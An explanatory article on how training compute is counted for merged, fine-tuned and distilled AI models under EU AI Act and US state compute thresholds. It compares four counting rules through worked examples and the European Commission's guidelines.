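# Counting training compute for merged and derivative AI models under regulatory thresholds

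## Training compute, model merging and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union and several American states place duties on the developers of models that took more than a fixed number of FLOP to train, for example 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). A developer can also make a new model by merging, which means combining the numbers that make up two or more finished models. Merging takes almost no computation, but training the earlier models took a lot. Whether the merged model exceeds a legal threshold depends on how much of that earlier training counts.

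### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer then uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually came next.

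Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss. For each weight, the computer calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the loss, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such update is a gradient step, and training repeats it many times. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) usually trained their models for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the source of most of the arithmetic below.

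Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training is the long first run on a very large dataset, and it gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce predictions from input text, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

### How to count the operations

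When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per weight. To find the gradient, the computer must then work backwards through the network, and Kaplan and colleagues put this backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward one, or 4 FLOP per weight. Together they make 6 FLOP per weight for every training token:

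C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, offer this formula to developers and work through several cases. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

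6 × (3.8×10^9) × (3.3×10^12) ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is higher, at 1.3×10^23 FLOP.

A developer who knows the hardware better than the architecture can instead multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP per second, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips running at half their peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second, needed about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is wide near a threshold, since a model reported at 8×10^24 FLOP might have taken 10.4×10^24.

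The formula has two known weaknesses. First, it omits the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues treat this computation as small as long as the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model) exceeds a twelfth of the passage length in tokens. The Commission's version of the condition uses the number of parameters instead of the width, which makes it far too easy to meet. For a passage of a million tokens, the original condition requires a width above 83,000, while practically every language model has more than 83,000 parameters. Second, P has to be smaller than the full parameter count for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on any one token. *LLMCarbon* (2023), a method for estimating the carbon footprint of language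 models, uses the size of the ordinary model on which the mixture is built.

Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2P FLOP per token. For the model with 3.8 billion parameters, that is 7.6×10^9 FLOP per token, and the model would have to process nearly 10 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before inference used as much compute as training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calls 6P FLOP per token for training and 2P for inference the standard approximation, and *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still uses it. Inference compute becomes large when inference is repeated many times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) multiplies 2P by the number of attempts a model makes at each problem, and the same multiplication gives the compute needed to test a long list of candidate merges.

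### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Let θ_A stand for all the weights of model A and θ_B for all the weights of model B. The merged model M has the weights

θ_M = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets B's share. If a certain weight is 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, and α is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. The computer does the same for every other weight. M has exactly as many weights as each parent and costs the same to run.

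The rule is the same with more than two parents. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one pre-trained model many times with different settings and averaged copies, instead of following the usual practice of keeping only the best one. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an average of selected copies of one large model reached 90.94% accuracy, against 90.78% for the best single copy. This small gain required no further training.

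Task-vector methods subtract the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, then add, subtract or scale these differences before adding the result to the base. Refinements such as TIES and DARE aim to prevent changes from different parent models from interfering with one another. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) lists both among the interference-aware methods.

Merging takes very little compute. The formula above needs two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 3P FLOP in all. For two parents with 3.8 billion parameters each, that is about 1.1×10^10 FLOP, the amount the model uses for one and a half tokens of inference. Training one of the parents took more than six trillion times as much.

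Parents nearly always descend from the same pre-trained model, because this makes their average more likely to work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with low basins where a model works well. A weighted average of two parents lies on the straight line between them. It will work if the loss stays low along the whole line, but it may fail badly if the loss rises partway, even when both parents are good. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so two models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay in the same basin. Song and Zheng also show that the loss of an even average of two models exceeds the mean of the parents' losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. The constant is larger where the landscape curves more sharply. Averaging parents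 that are close together therefore adds little loss.

Models trained separately from scratch are also harder to merge because their internal units are arranged in unrelated orders. Shuffling the units in a layer and rearranging the connecting weights to match doesn't change what the network computes, so separate training runs can settle on different orders. Averaging the models' weights position by position then mixes unrelated quantities. The units can be aligned before merging, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this step as a requirement when the base models differ. Models derived from the same base inherit its order and can skip this step.

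The shared ancestor matters for the accounting because training it usually took most of the compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Two parent models fine-tuned from the same base therefore usually share nearly all of their training operations.

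### The thresholds and the reasons for them

The duties in the two EU rows below follow the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. The entries for the three states are based on a law-firm note published on Mondaq, a legal news site, in July 2026, and the federal row is based on Heim and Koessler.

| Training compute above | Rule | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: the Commission's indicative sign of a general-purpose AI model, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
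| 10^25 FLOP | EU: AI Act, Article 51, presumption of high-impact capabilities and so of systemic risk | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26 FLOP | California: SB 53 (2025) | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and safety frameworks, with heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
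| 10^26 FLOP | New York: RAISE Act (2025) | Transparency reports, incident reports, safety frameworks |
| 10^26 FLOP | Illinois: SB 315 (2026) | Duties close to California's, plus yearly independent audits of the larger developers from 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | United States: Executive Order 14110 (2023), since rescinded | Notice to the federal government, reports on the security of the weights, results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave |

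The lower EU figure comes from guidelines that do not bind developers, and a model below it can still count as general-purpose, while one above it may not. The higher figure is in the Act itself, which still set it at 10^25 on 27 July 2026 and lets the Commission change it, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. Far fewer models exceed the American threshold of 10^26. According to Mondaq, a handful did in mid-2026, and analysts expected about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

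Legislators chose compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Large runs need thousands of chips, so companies plan them closely, and a regulator can demand notice or security measures before the model is trained. The model's capabilities can't be tested until later. The Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, so the law doesn't need a separate limit for each. The cost of training also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that chip rental cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, so a high threshold doesn't affect small firms and university groups.

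Compute is also a rough guide to capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, if the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. With their fitted exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability can bring greater risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that both relationships are imprecise. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can help a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 20. Partly for this reason, they would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

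Even for a single model, there is disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler advise counting only pre-training, because the known scaling curves describe pre-training and because measuring every fine-tuned copy again would be burdensome. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning. Merging widens the disagreement, because the argument for compute thresholds assumes that one developer plans and pays for one training run. Someone who downloads two models and averages their weights has done neither, and may not know how much compute was used to train them.

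Suppose a base model is pre-trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. One developer fine-tunes it with another 1.5×10^24, producing model A, with a total of 9.5×10^24. Another fine-tunes the same base with 1.2×10^24, producing model B, with a total of 9.2×10^24. Both are under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A third person then averages A and B, using too little compute to change any of these figures. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. Whether the merged model exceeds the threshold depends on which of these operations one counts, and how many times.

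## Four ways to count the compute of a model made from other models

A model's ancestry can be drawn as a graph in which each model is a point, called a node, and an arrow runs from each parent to every model that inherits its weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) defines such a graph for all public models. The arrows never form a loop, because no model can be its own ancestor.

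An arrow connects two models only if one inherited weights from the other. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face, uses the same test. It counts a model as derived if its developer trained, compressed or merged another model's weights, but not if the developer only copied the architecture or code. A model that learned from another model's written answers therefore has no arrow from it.

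Each node's value is the compute used for gradient steps after its parents were finished. A pre-trained base model has no parents, so its value covers the whole pre-training run. In the example of a base model with two fine-tuned descendants, the values are 8×10^24 FLOP for the base, 1.5×10^24 for A and 1.2×10^24 for B. Their merge, M, has a value of zero because averaging involves no gradient steps.

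### The four counts

Let t(X) stand for the number at model X's node. The counts are then:

- **New-training-only count:** t(X) alone.
- **Largest-parent count:** t(X), plus the largest-parent count of whichever parent has the highest one.
- **Summed count:** t(X), plus the summed counts of all the parents.
- **Each-operation-once count:** t(X), plus the number at every ancestor's node, with each ancestor entered a single time.

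For M, the new-training-only count is zero. The largest-parent count is A's total, 9.5×10^24. The summed count adds A's total to B's, which gives 1.87×10^25 and includes the base model's training twice. The each-operation-once count includes that training once, which gives (8 + 1.5 + 1.2)×10^24 = 1.07×10^25. M therefore exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 under the summed and each-operation-once counts, but not under the other two. If every figure were ten times larger, only the same two counts would exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

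Counting each operation once gives a total 7% above the threshold, which is within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts. So even if everyone agreed to count this way, they might disagree about whether M exceeds the threshold.

The largest-parent, summed and each-operation-once counts can differ only when a model in the lineage has more than one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the tree that repeated fine-tuning produces, in which every model except the pre-trained root has exactly one parent. Only one route leads from the root to any model in such a tree, so the three counts give the same total. Merging creates additional routes. The largest-parent count includes only the route with the most compute. The each-operation-once count includes every ancestor once, however many routes it is on. The summed count includes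 an ancestor again for each route that leads from it to the merged model, so it is never lower than the each-operation-once count, which is never lower than the largest-parent count.

Now suppose that two developers each train a model from scratch with 6×10^24 FLOP, and someone merges the two models. The models share no ancestor, so no compute is counted twice, and the summed and each-operation-once counts are both 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The largest-parent count is 6×10^24 FLOP. Such merges are unusual. *MERGE³* (2025), a method for finding good merges on a single consumer graphics card, accepts only parents fine-tuned from the same base model, and *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging such models is by far the most widely adopted approach in the open-source community. In most real merges, then, the summed count is higher than the each-operation-once count, usually by at least the full compute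 used to train the base model.

### Hard cases

The table applies the counts to these two examples and to several harder ones. Its figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Merged model | Largest-parent | Summed | Each-operation-once | New-training-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, fine-tuned from one base | 9.5 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Two unrelated models of 6 each | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
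| A finished model of 9 and its own earlier copy, saved at 6 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| A model of 2 and an unrelated model of 20 that supplies 1% of the average, or one layer in forty | 20 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| A merge of two merges, A with B and B with C | 9.5 | 36.9 | 11.7 | 0 |
| A run of 16 divided into two runs of 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

**A model averaged with its own checkpoint.** Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In the third row, a developer averages a finished model with a checkpoint saved two-thirds of the way through its training. The summed count includes the first 6×10^24 operations twice, because training continued from that checkpoint to produce the finished model. A run of 9×10^24 operations is therefore counted as 1.5×10^25, which exceeds the threshold without any further training. Averaging ten checkpoints from near the end of the run would raise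 the summed count to almost ten times the compute the run used.

The new-training-only count, by contrast, is too low. Both parents were finished before the merge, so the merged model counts as zero. The largest-parent and each-operation-once counts both give 9×10^24 FLOP, the amount of compute actually used. Under the new-training-only count, a developer could spend 10^26 FLOP training a model, average its last two checkpoints, and release the result with a count of zero.

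In the fourth row, a model trained with little compute supplies 99% of the average, and one trained with much more supplies 1%. The merged weights are so close to the low-compute model's that the two should behave much alike, yet every count except new-training-only includes the high-compute model's training in full. The largest-parent count looks especially odd here, since its whole total comes from the parent that contributed least.

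Another method is to multiply each parent's compute by its share of the average. In this case that gives 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.18, which seems sensible. But an average can't exceed its largest member, so an even merge of two unrelated models of 8×10^24 would count as 8×10^24, even though training them took 16×10^24 in total. Shares can also be negative, because some merges subtract a fine-tuned model's changes, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, a tool for working out a model's parents from its weights. Multiplying by a negative share would deduct training that the merge depended on. Ignoring every parent with a share below, say, 5% would let a developer avoid counting a run by dividing it into 25 branches and giving each one 4%.

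**Only some layers from a parent.** A merger can also copy whole layers instead of averaging them. If one layer in forty comes from the high-compute parent, the totals are the same as for the 1% parent and look just as excessive. Counting only one-fortieth of that parent's training run would ignore how the discarded layers helped to train the one that was kept. Every token in the run passed through all forty layers, and the gradient for any one layer depended on the layers above and below it. The operations that produced a single layer therefore cannot be cleanly separated from the rest, although counting the whole run clearly overstates what the new model received.

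**A merge of merges.** Suppose a third model, C, is fine-tuned from the same base using 1×10^24 FLOP. One person averages A with B, another averages B with C, and a third averages the two results. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the summed count is (9.5 + 9.2) + (9.2 + 9.0) = 36.9, which includes the base model's training four times and B's fine-tuning twice.

The same model, with identical weights, could be made in one step as a weighted average of one quarter A, one half B and one quarter C. The summed count would then be 9.5 + 9.2 + 9.0 = 27.7, because there are only three parents to add. The other counts would not change. A measure of a model's training shouldn't depend on the order in which someone did the averaging.

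*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses models' family relations to predict their test scores, lists 143 models in the family of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. The descendants came from one or more merges, fine-tuning, or both.

A developer who wants to use 1.6×10^25 FLOP can train two models with 8×10^24 each and merge them. The largest-parent count would then be half the actual total, even though the developer used as many operations as a single run would have taken. With ten equal branches, it would be a tenth. That is absurd for a measure of training, even if the merged model is worse than one trained in a single long run. The new-training-only count is even less accurate because it would be zero.

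Branches can also merge and separate repeatedly. Suppose the developer does the same work in four rounds. In each round, two copies receive 2×10^24 FLOP each, and their average becomes the starting point for the next round. The largest-parent count is again 8×10^24. The summed count includes inherited compute twice at each merge, so it rises from 4 to 12, 28 and finally 60×10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the work done. Only the each-operation-once count stays at 1.6×10^25 however often the branches merge. This matters because ordinary training also combines results from many chips. Each chip processes part of a batch, and the system averages their gradients at every step. As merges become more frequent, there is no obvious point at which two runs become one.

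*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, discusses a related way to avoid oversight, in which a developer spreads training over several data centres or cloud providers. It argues that a threshold set slightly above current models would make this difficult, because the next generation usually needs about ten times the compute, and the developer would have to involve more than ten providers. Under the largest-parent count, a developer would likewise need at least ten branches to keep the count for 10^26 FLOP of training from exceeding 10^25 FLOP, but could run them all in the same building.

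### What a person must know to apply each count

The new-training-only count requires only the merging developer's own records. The largest-parent and summed counts require one total for each parent, calculated by the same rule. If the developers of A and B publish totals of 9.5×10^24 and 9.2×10^24, the merging developer can take the higher figure or add the two without knowing about earlier ancestors.

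Those totals aren't enough for the each-operation-once count, because the merger must also know how much training the parents share. For two parents, the calculation is

each-operation-once count = total of A + total of B − shared training + new training

With 8×10^24 FLOP shared between A and B, the total is 1.07×10^25. If A and B were unrelated, it would be 1.87×10^25, and if B were an ancestor of A, it would be 9.5×10^24. In a larger family, whoever merges the models needs to know the compute spent on each ancestor separately and which models were derived from which.

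Partial knowledge is often enough to decide whether a merge exceeds a threshold. If any parent's total is above the threshold, the count that includes each operation once is too. If the sum of the parents' totals and any new training is below the threshold, so is that count. The developer needs to trace the ancestry only when the threshold falls between the largest parent's total and that sum, as it does for A and B.

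A model's ancestry often isn't recorded. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. The field for naming one is optional, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that nobody verifies what developers enter.

Their tool can recover some of the missing links. It samples weights from the same positions in the merged model and in candidate parents, then finds the mixture of candidates that best reproduces the merged values. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares came within 0.011 of the true ones. The method has difficulty estimating separate shares for candidates whose fine-tuning changed the weights in nearly the same way, and it rejects merges that alter the number of layers. The first weakness has little effect on a count that includes each operation once, because that count doesn't use the shares and two closely related candidates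 usually have most of their compute in common. A greater obstacle is that identifying a parent doesn't reveal how much compute went into it.

If a parent model's developer has published nothing, whoever merges the models has to estimate the parent's training compute. An open model's files give its number of parameters, but often not its number of training tokens. *Estimation*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes two methods for such cases. Researchers can use the hardware method with typical values in place of missing ones. If they know too little even for that, they can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known, and infer the compute that such scores usually require.

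Epoch's confidence labels for these estimates stand for 90% ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. Even with the narrowest range, a base model estimated at 8×10^24 FLOP could have taken anywhere from 2.7×10^24 to 2.4×10^25 FLOP to train. That range is too wide to determine whether a merge exceeds 10^25 FLOP under any count that includes the parents, and it is much wider than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

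A rule could instead assign a default value to unknown compute, but a default of zero would reward developers who conceal their compute, and a default equal to the threshold would impose duties on someone who merged two small, poorly documented models. The European Commission uses fixed limits in a different test, which decides whether someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The limit in that test is usually one-third of the original model's compute, but a fixed limit applies if the modifier can't know or estimate that compute. This helps to judge the size of a modification, but it doesn't supply the missing total for a parent model.

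### How databases record derived models

The guide to Epoch AI's database defines a model's training compute as the total, including pre-training and any "pretrained base models used as components". For a model fine-tuned from one base, this definition gives the same total as the largest-parent, summed and each-operation-once counts. The database also has a separate field for fine-tuning compute.

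The guide has no rule for merged models or shared ancestors. Its reference to base models "used as components" could mean that the compiler should add every parent's total, which would be the summed count. But the database's base-model field accepts only one entry, so a compiler could enter the common base of A and B there, but not both parents. The compute field includes the compute used to train an earlier published model, while the training-time field leaves out the time spent training it.

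The database gives training compute for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), a base model for 709 (19%) and fine-tuning compute for 260 (7%). Many models have no base model, so the low figure there doesn't necessarily mean data is missing. Still, a developer merging models can't count on finding a parent model in the database.

Records built from Hugging Face are better at showing family relations. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 documented models and found more than 65,000 links between them. If each model had at most one parent, there would be fewer links than models, so at least 2,000 of these links must lead to models with several parents. However, their map doesn't record how much compute each step took. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* separates merged from fine-tuned models, but it puts original base models in the same "other" group as models with incomplete histories, so anyone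 calculating compute can't tell from that label whether a model has no ancestors or unknown ones.

### The case for and against each count

Fairness is one argument for the new-training-only count, since a person who averages two downloaded models has trained nothing. Regulators would also have fewer people to supervise, which is partly why Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the count.

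Its weakness is that a developer can split training into stages, even without a merge. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer who has a model below the threshold and trains it further with another amount below the threshold. If only the latest amount counts, the total can exceed the threshold without any single stage doing so. Two stages of 9×10^24 FLOP each would total 1.8×10^25 FLOP but be counted as 9×10^24.

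Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base the figure on a published scaling law, which predicts that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, about the smallest improvement distinguishable from random variation. This would exempt most fine-tuning, but it doesn't resolve the merging problem. A's fine-tuning would count because it used 18.75% of the base model's compute, while B's would not because it used exactly 15%, so counting each operation once would give a total of 9.5×10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos also say that several rounds of fine-tuning should be added together. If that includes rounds done in parallel on separate copies, A's and B's add up to 33.75%, both count, and the total is again 1.07×10^25.

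Under the largest-parent count, a merged model inherits only the training compute of its largest parent, so without new training it can exceed a threshold only if that parent already did. Someone who combines two unregulated models therefore never acquires duties unexpectedly. The count is also close to the measure Heim and Koessler prefer, the compute of the main pre-training run, because that run usually accounts for most of the largest parent's total. But a company could also stay below the threshold by deliberately dividing one large run into smaller models and merging them, and such a company is much closer to the developers the thresholds were written for.

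The summed count is the cautious choice for a regulator mainly worried about missing a powerful model. It never falls below the number of operations performed, it catches a divided run, and it needs only the parents' totals. But it grows quickly in ordinary use. If a hobbyist averaged 13 models fine-tuned from the base of 8×10^24, each with the 1% of extra compute that Heim and Koessler consider typical, the summed count would be 1.05×10^26, which exceeds the American thresholds as well as the European one. Only 9.04×10^24 operations were performed, which is below all of these thresholds. The summed count is so much higher because it includes the base model's training 13 times.

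Of the four methods, counting each operation once best qualifies as a measurement, because the result equals the number of training operations in the model's ancestry and doesn't change with the order of the merges or the number of branches. However, it requires a complete record of that ancestry, which few people who merge models could supply today. A law could reduce that burden by requiring developers to publish the compute of each training stage and the name of the parent model.

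Counting each operation once is open to a more basic objection that better records wouldn't remove, and the same objection applies to the summed count. Averaging ten unrelated models, each trained with 1.1×10^24 FLOP, produces a model with an each-operation-once count of 1.1×10^25 FLOP. That count correctly measures how much training took place, but the law uses it as a sign of what the model can do. The scaling curves that justify compute thresholds describe models trained in one run, and they give no reason to expect the averaged model to match a single model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

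## What the EU AI Act counts in a merged model

Under the EU's AI Act, training compute is only an indicator of what a model can do, and a developer may argue that it is misleading in a particular case. The Act doesn't explain how to calculate training compute for a merged model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the parent models' training counts, but the Commission has not said whether training that two parents share counts once or twice.

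### The Act and its recital

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used ..." exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The word "cumulative" suggests that earlier stages of training count, so fine-tuning a model wouldn't reset its total. The phrase "its training" is less clear, because averaging models A and B involves no gradient steps, and someone could argue that the merged model, M, had no training of its own.

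Under Recital 111, the cumulative amount of computation includes computation used in activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Merging isn't among the examples, but "such as" shows that the list isn't exhaustive, so merging could also count. Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals impose no duties by themselves.

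The compute used to train A and B arguably counts toward the merged model M, even if A's developer intended to improve A and wasn't thinking of a merged model, because whoever made M chose those weights for the abilities that training had given them. Excluding that compute would also let a company reset its total to zero by averaging two checkpoints, which the legislators probably didn't want.

### The Commission's rule on merging

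The European Commission addresses merging directly in Annex A.1 of its July 2025 guidelines. The annex's general principle is that providers, the companies or people who develop a model and place it on the market under their own name, should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

If someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the cumulative total should include the compute used to train the weights that were combined. The same applies if someone starts a new model from existing weights, as in fine-tuning, so A's total includes the compute used to train its base model.

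This rule excludes the new-training-only count. It is also difficult to reconcile with the largest-parent count, because the Commission asks for the compute behind all the combined weights and makes no exception for the parent that took less compute to train. It also sets no minimum share, so a model that supplies 1% of an average, or one layer in forty, adds the compute from its entire training run to the total.

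### A shared ancestor, counted once or twice

A provider could include the compute behind M's combined weights using either the summed count (1.87×10^25 FLOP) or a count that includes each operation only once (1.07×10^25 FLOP), since both fit the rule.

Both figures are above 10^25, so the choice doesn't affect the presumption for M. It would matter more if the fine-tuning were smaller, as it usually is in practice. The table repeats the calculation with fine-tuning at 1% of pre-training, the share that Heim and Koessler consider typical. Figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

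| Base model | Fine-tuning of the two parents | Total with the base counted once | Total with the base counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 and 1.2 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 8.16 | 16.16 |
| 4.5 | 0.045 and 0.045 | 4.59 | 9.09 |

With two parents and 1% fine-tuning each, the two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold if the base model took between about 4.95×10^24 and 9.8×10^24 FLOP to train. With ten such parents, the range begins at 9.9×10^23 FLOP, so a merge of ten lightly fine-tuned copies could exceed the threshold even though the base model took only about a tenth of that amount.

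The wording of the Act favours counting the base model's pre-training once. Article 51(2) concerns the computation "used" for training, and the pre-training happened only once. The Commission's general principle supports this reading, because an operation adds no compute when a second model inherits its results. Adding the component models' totals would also penalise checkpoint averaging by counting a single run many times.

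The argument for adding totals is mainly convenience, since it requires only one figure per parent and no record of the parents' ancestry. An earlier version of the rule also fits this method slightly better. In April 2025 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a draft for comment titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft required the provider to include the compute used to train "the original models". Each original model has its own total, and the obvious way to include several totals is to add them. The July version refers to the combined weights instead, but that wording doesn't settle the matter either.

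The draft covered models made by combining "smaller models". It gave mixture-of-experts as the example and did not mention merging or averaging. That was a poor example because developers usually train the parts of such a mixture together, so there are no original models to count. The July version removes both the example and the word "smaller", so it plainly covers an average of two models that are each as large as the result.

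In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that compute for "any shared base model should be counted once", with the compute unique to each parent then added. (Lennart Heim, a co-author, also wrote an earlier paper with Koessler that has a similar title.) For an average of checkpoints, only the training between one checkpoint and the next is new. Under this rule, the total for M is 1.07×10^25. They reject the full sum of the parents' compute because merging usually improves a model by much less than that sum would suggest. They also worry that a harsh rule would discourage a useful technique, since some leading developers already merge parallel branches of their training runs.

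The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study with a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study came from a pool of outside experts whose input the Commission says it considered for the guidelines. But the guidelines contain no equivalent sentence about shared base models, so a provider who counts a shared base only once is relying on the better reading of an unclear rule.

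Erben and colleagues are less convincing on models assembled from other models without averaging. If a developer used ten existing models of 10^25 FLOP each as the experts in one mixture, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way and suggest revisiting the rule if anyone does. It is odd to add up the compute of ten unrelated models when they are averaged but not when they are placed side by side, since the mixture starts with all ten sets of weights and an average keeps only a blend of them. The Commission applies one rule to both cases, which is simpler and harder to exploit.

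### Whether the rule applies at 10^23 FLOP

The EU's lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, indicates whether a model is general-purpose. For this figure, the European Commission defines "training compute" in Annex A.1 as only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The broader cumulative amount applies when assessing whether a model presents systemic risk, and the merging rule is part of the instructions for calculating that amount.

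The two meanings differ for synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. Suppose a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten. The computation used to generate all 100 counts towards the cumulative amount, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Generating the samples doesn't directly update any parameters, so that computation doesn't count towards 10^23.

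Under the narrower meaning, a merged model could have three different totals. The Commission's list includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train. Suppose two people each fine-tune it with another 1% of that compute, and a third averages the weights of the two fine-tuned models. If only gradient steps applied to the merged model count, its total is zero. If the gradient steps applied to its parents also count, the total is 7.65×10^22 FLOP when the base model's training is included once and 1.5×10^23 when it is included twice. Only the last total exceeds 10^23.

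The best reading is that the parents' gradient steps count at both thresholds, even though the merging rule mentions only the cumulative amount. A fine-tuned model starts with parameters that earlier gradient steps produced, and it would be strange to say that those steps had not directly shaped it. The parents' steps shaped the merged model's parameters in much the same way, so a total of zero would be hard to defend.

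In practice the question affects few merges. Six of the eight models on the Commission's list needed more than 10^23 FLOP on their own, although the largest has only 3.8 billion parameters. The 10^23 figure is also only an indication. The AI Office's April draft proposed 10^22, which would have covered far more small models. The Commission raised the figure because several of the examples behind the draft were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

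### Why distillation is treated differently

In distillation, a developer runs an existing model, the teacher, on many inputs and trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student inherits no weights from the teacher. Under Annex A.1, the developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher.

This can make a large difference. Suppose training the teacher took 2×10^25 FLOP, while the student is a tenth of its size and needs 10^24 FLOP for its own training. The European Commission leaves out only the teacher's training, so the cost of running the teacher probably does count, as it does for other private synthetic data. At 2 FLOP per parameter and token, against 6 for training, one pass of the larger teacher over the student's data costs

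(2 × 10) / 6 ≈ 3.3 times the student's own training

The student's total is then 4.3×10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. If the teacher's weights were instead averaged with those of another model of the same size, all 2×10^25 FLOP of the teacher's training compute would count toward the merged model's total, even if the teacher had a weight of only 1% in the average.

There are two reasonable grounds for the distinction. First, a distilled student must go through its own training, which is counted, while merging takes almost no compute, so leaving out the parents' training would leave almost nothing to count. Second, inherited weights are much easier to trace than inherited knowledge. Public text already contains a great deal of writing by language models, and a developer may not be able to tell it from other text. The Commission gives this as its reason for leaving out the compute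 used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If teachers' training counted, almost every new model would have to include some compute from older ones, in amounts that nobody could calculate. Erben and colleagues add that even complete records wouldn't show how much of a teacher's training had improved the data it produced.

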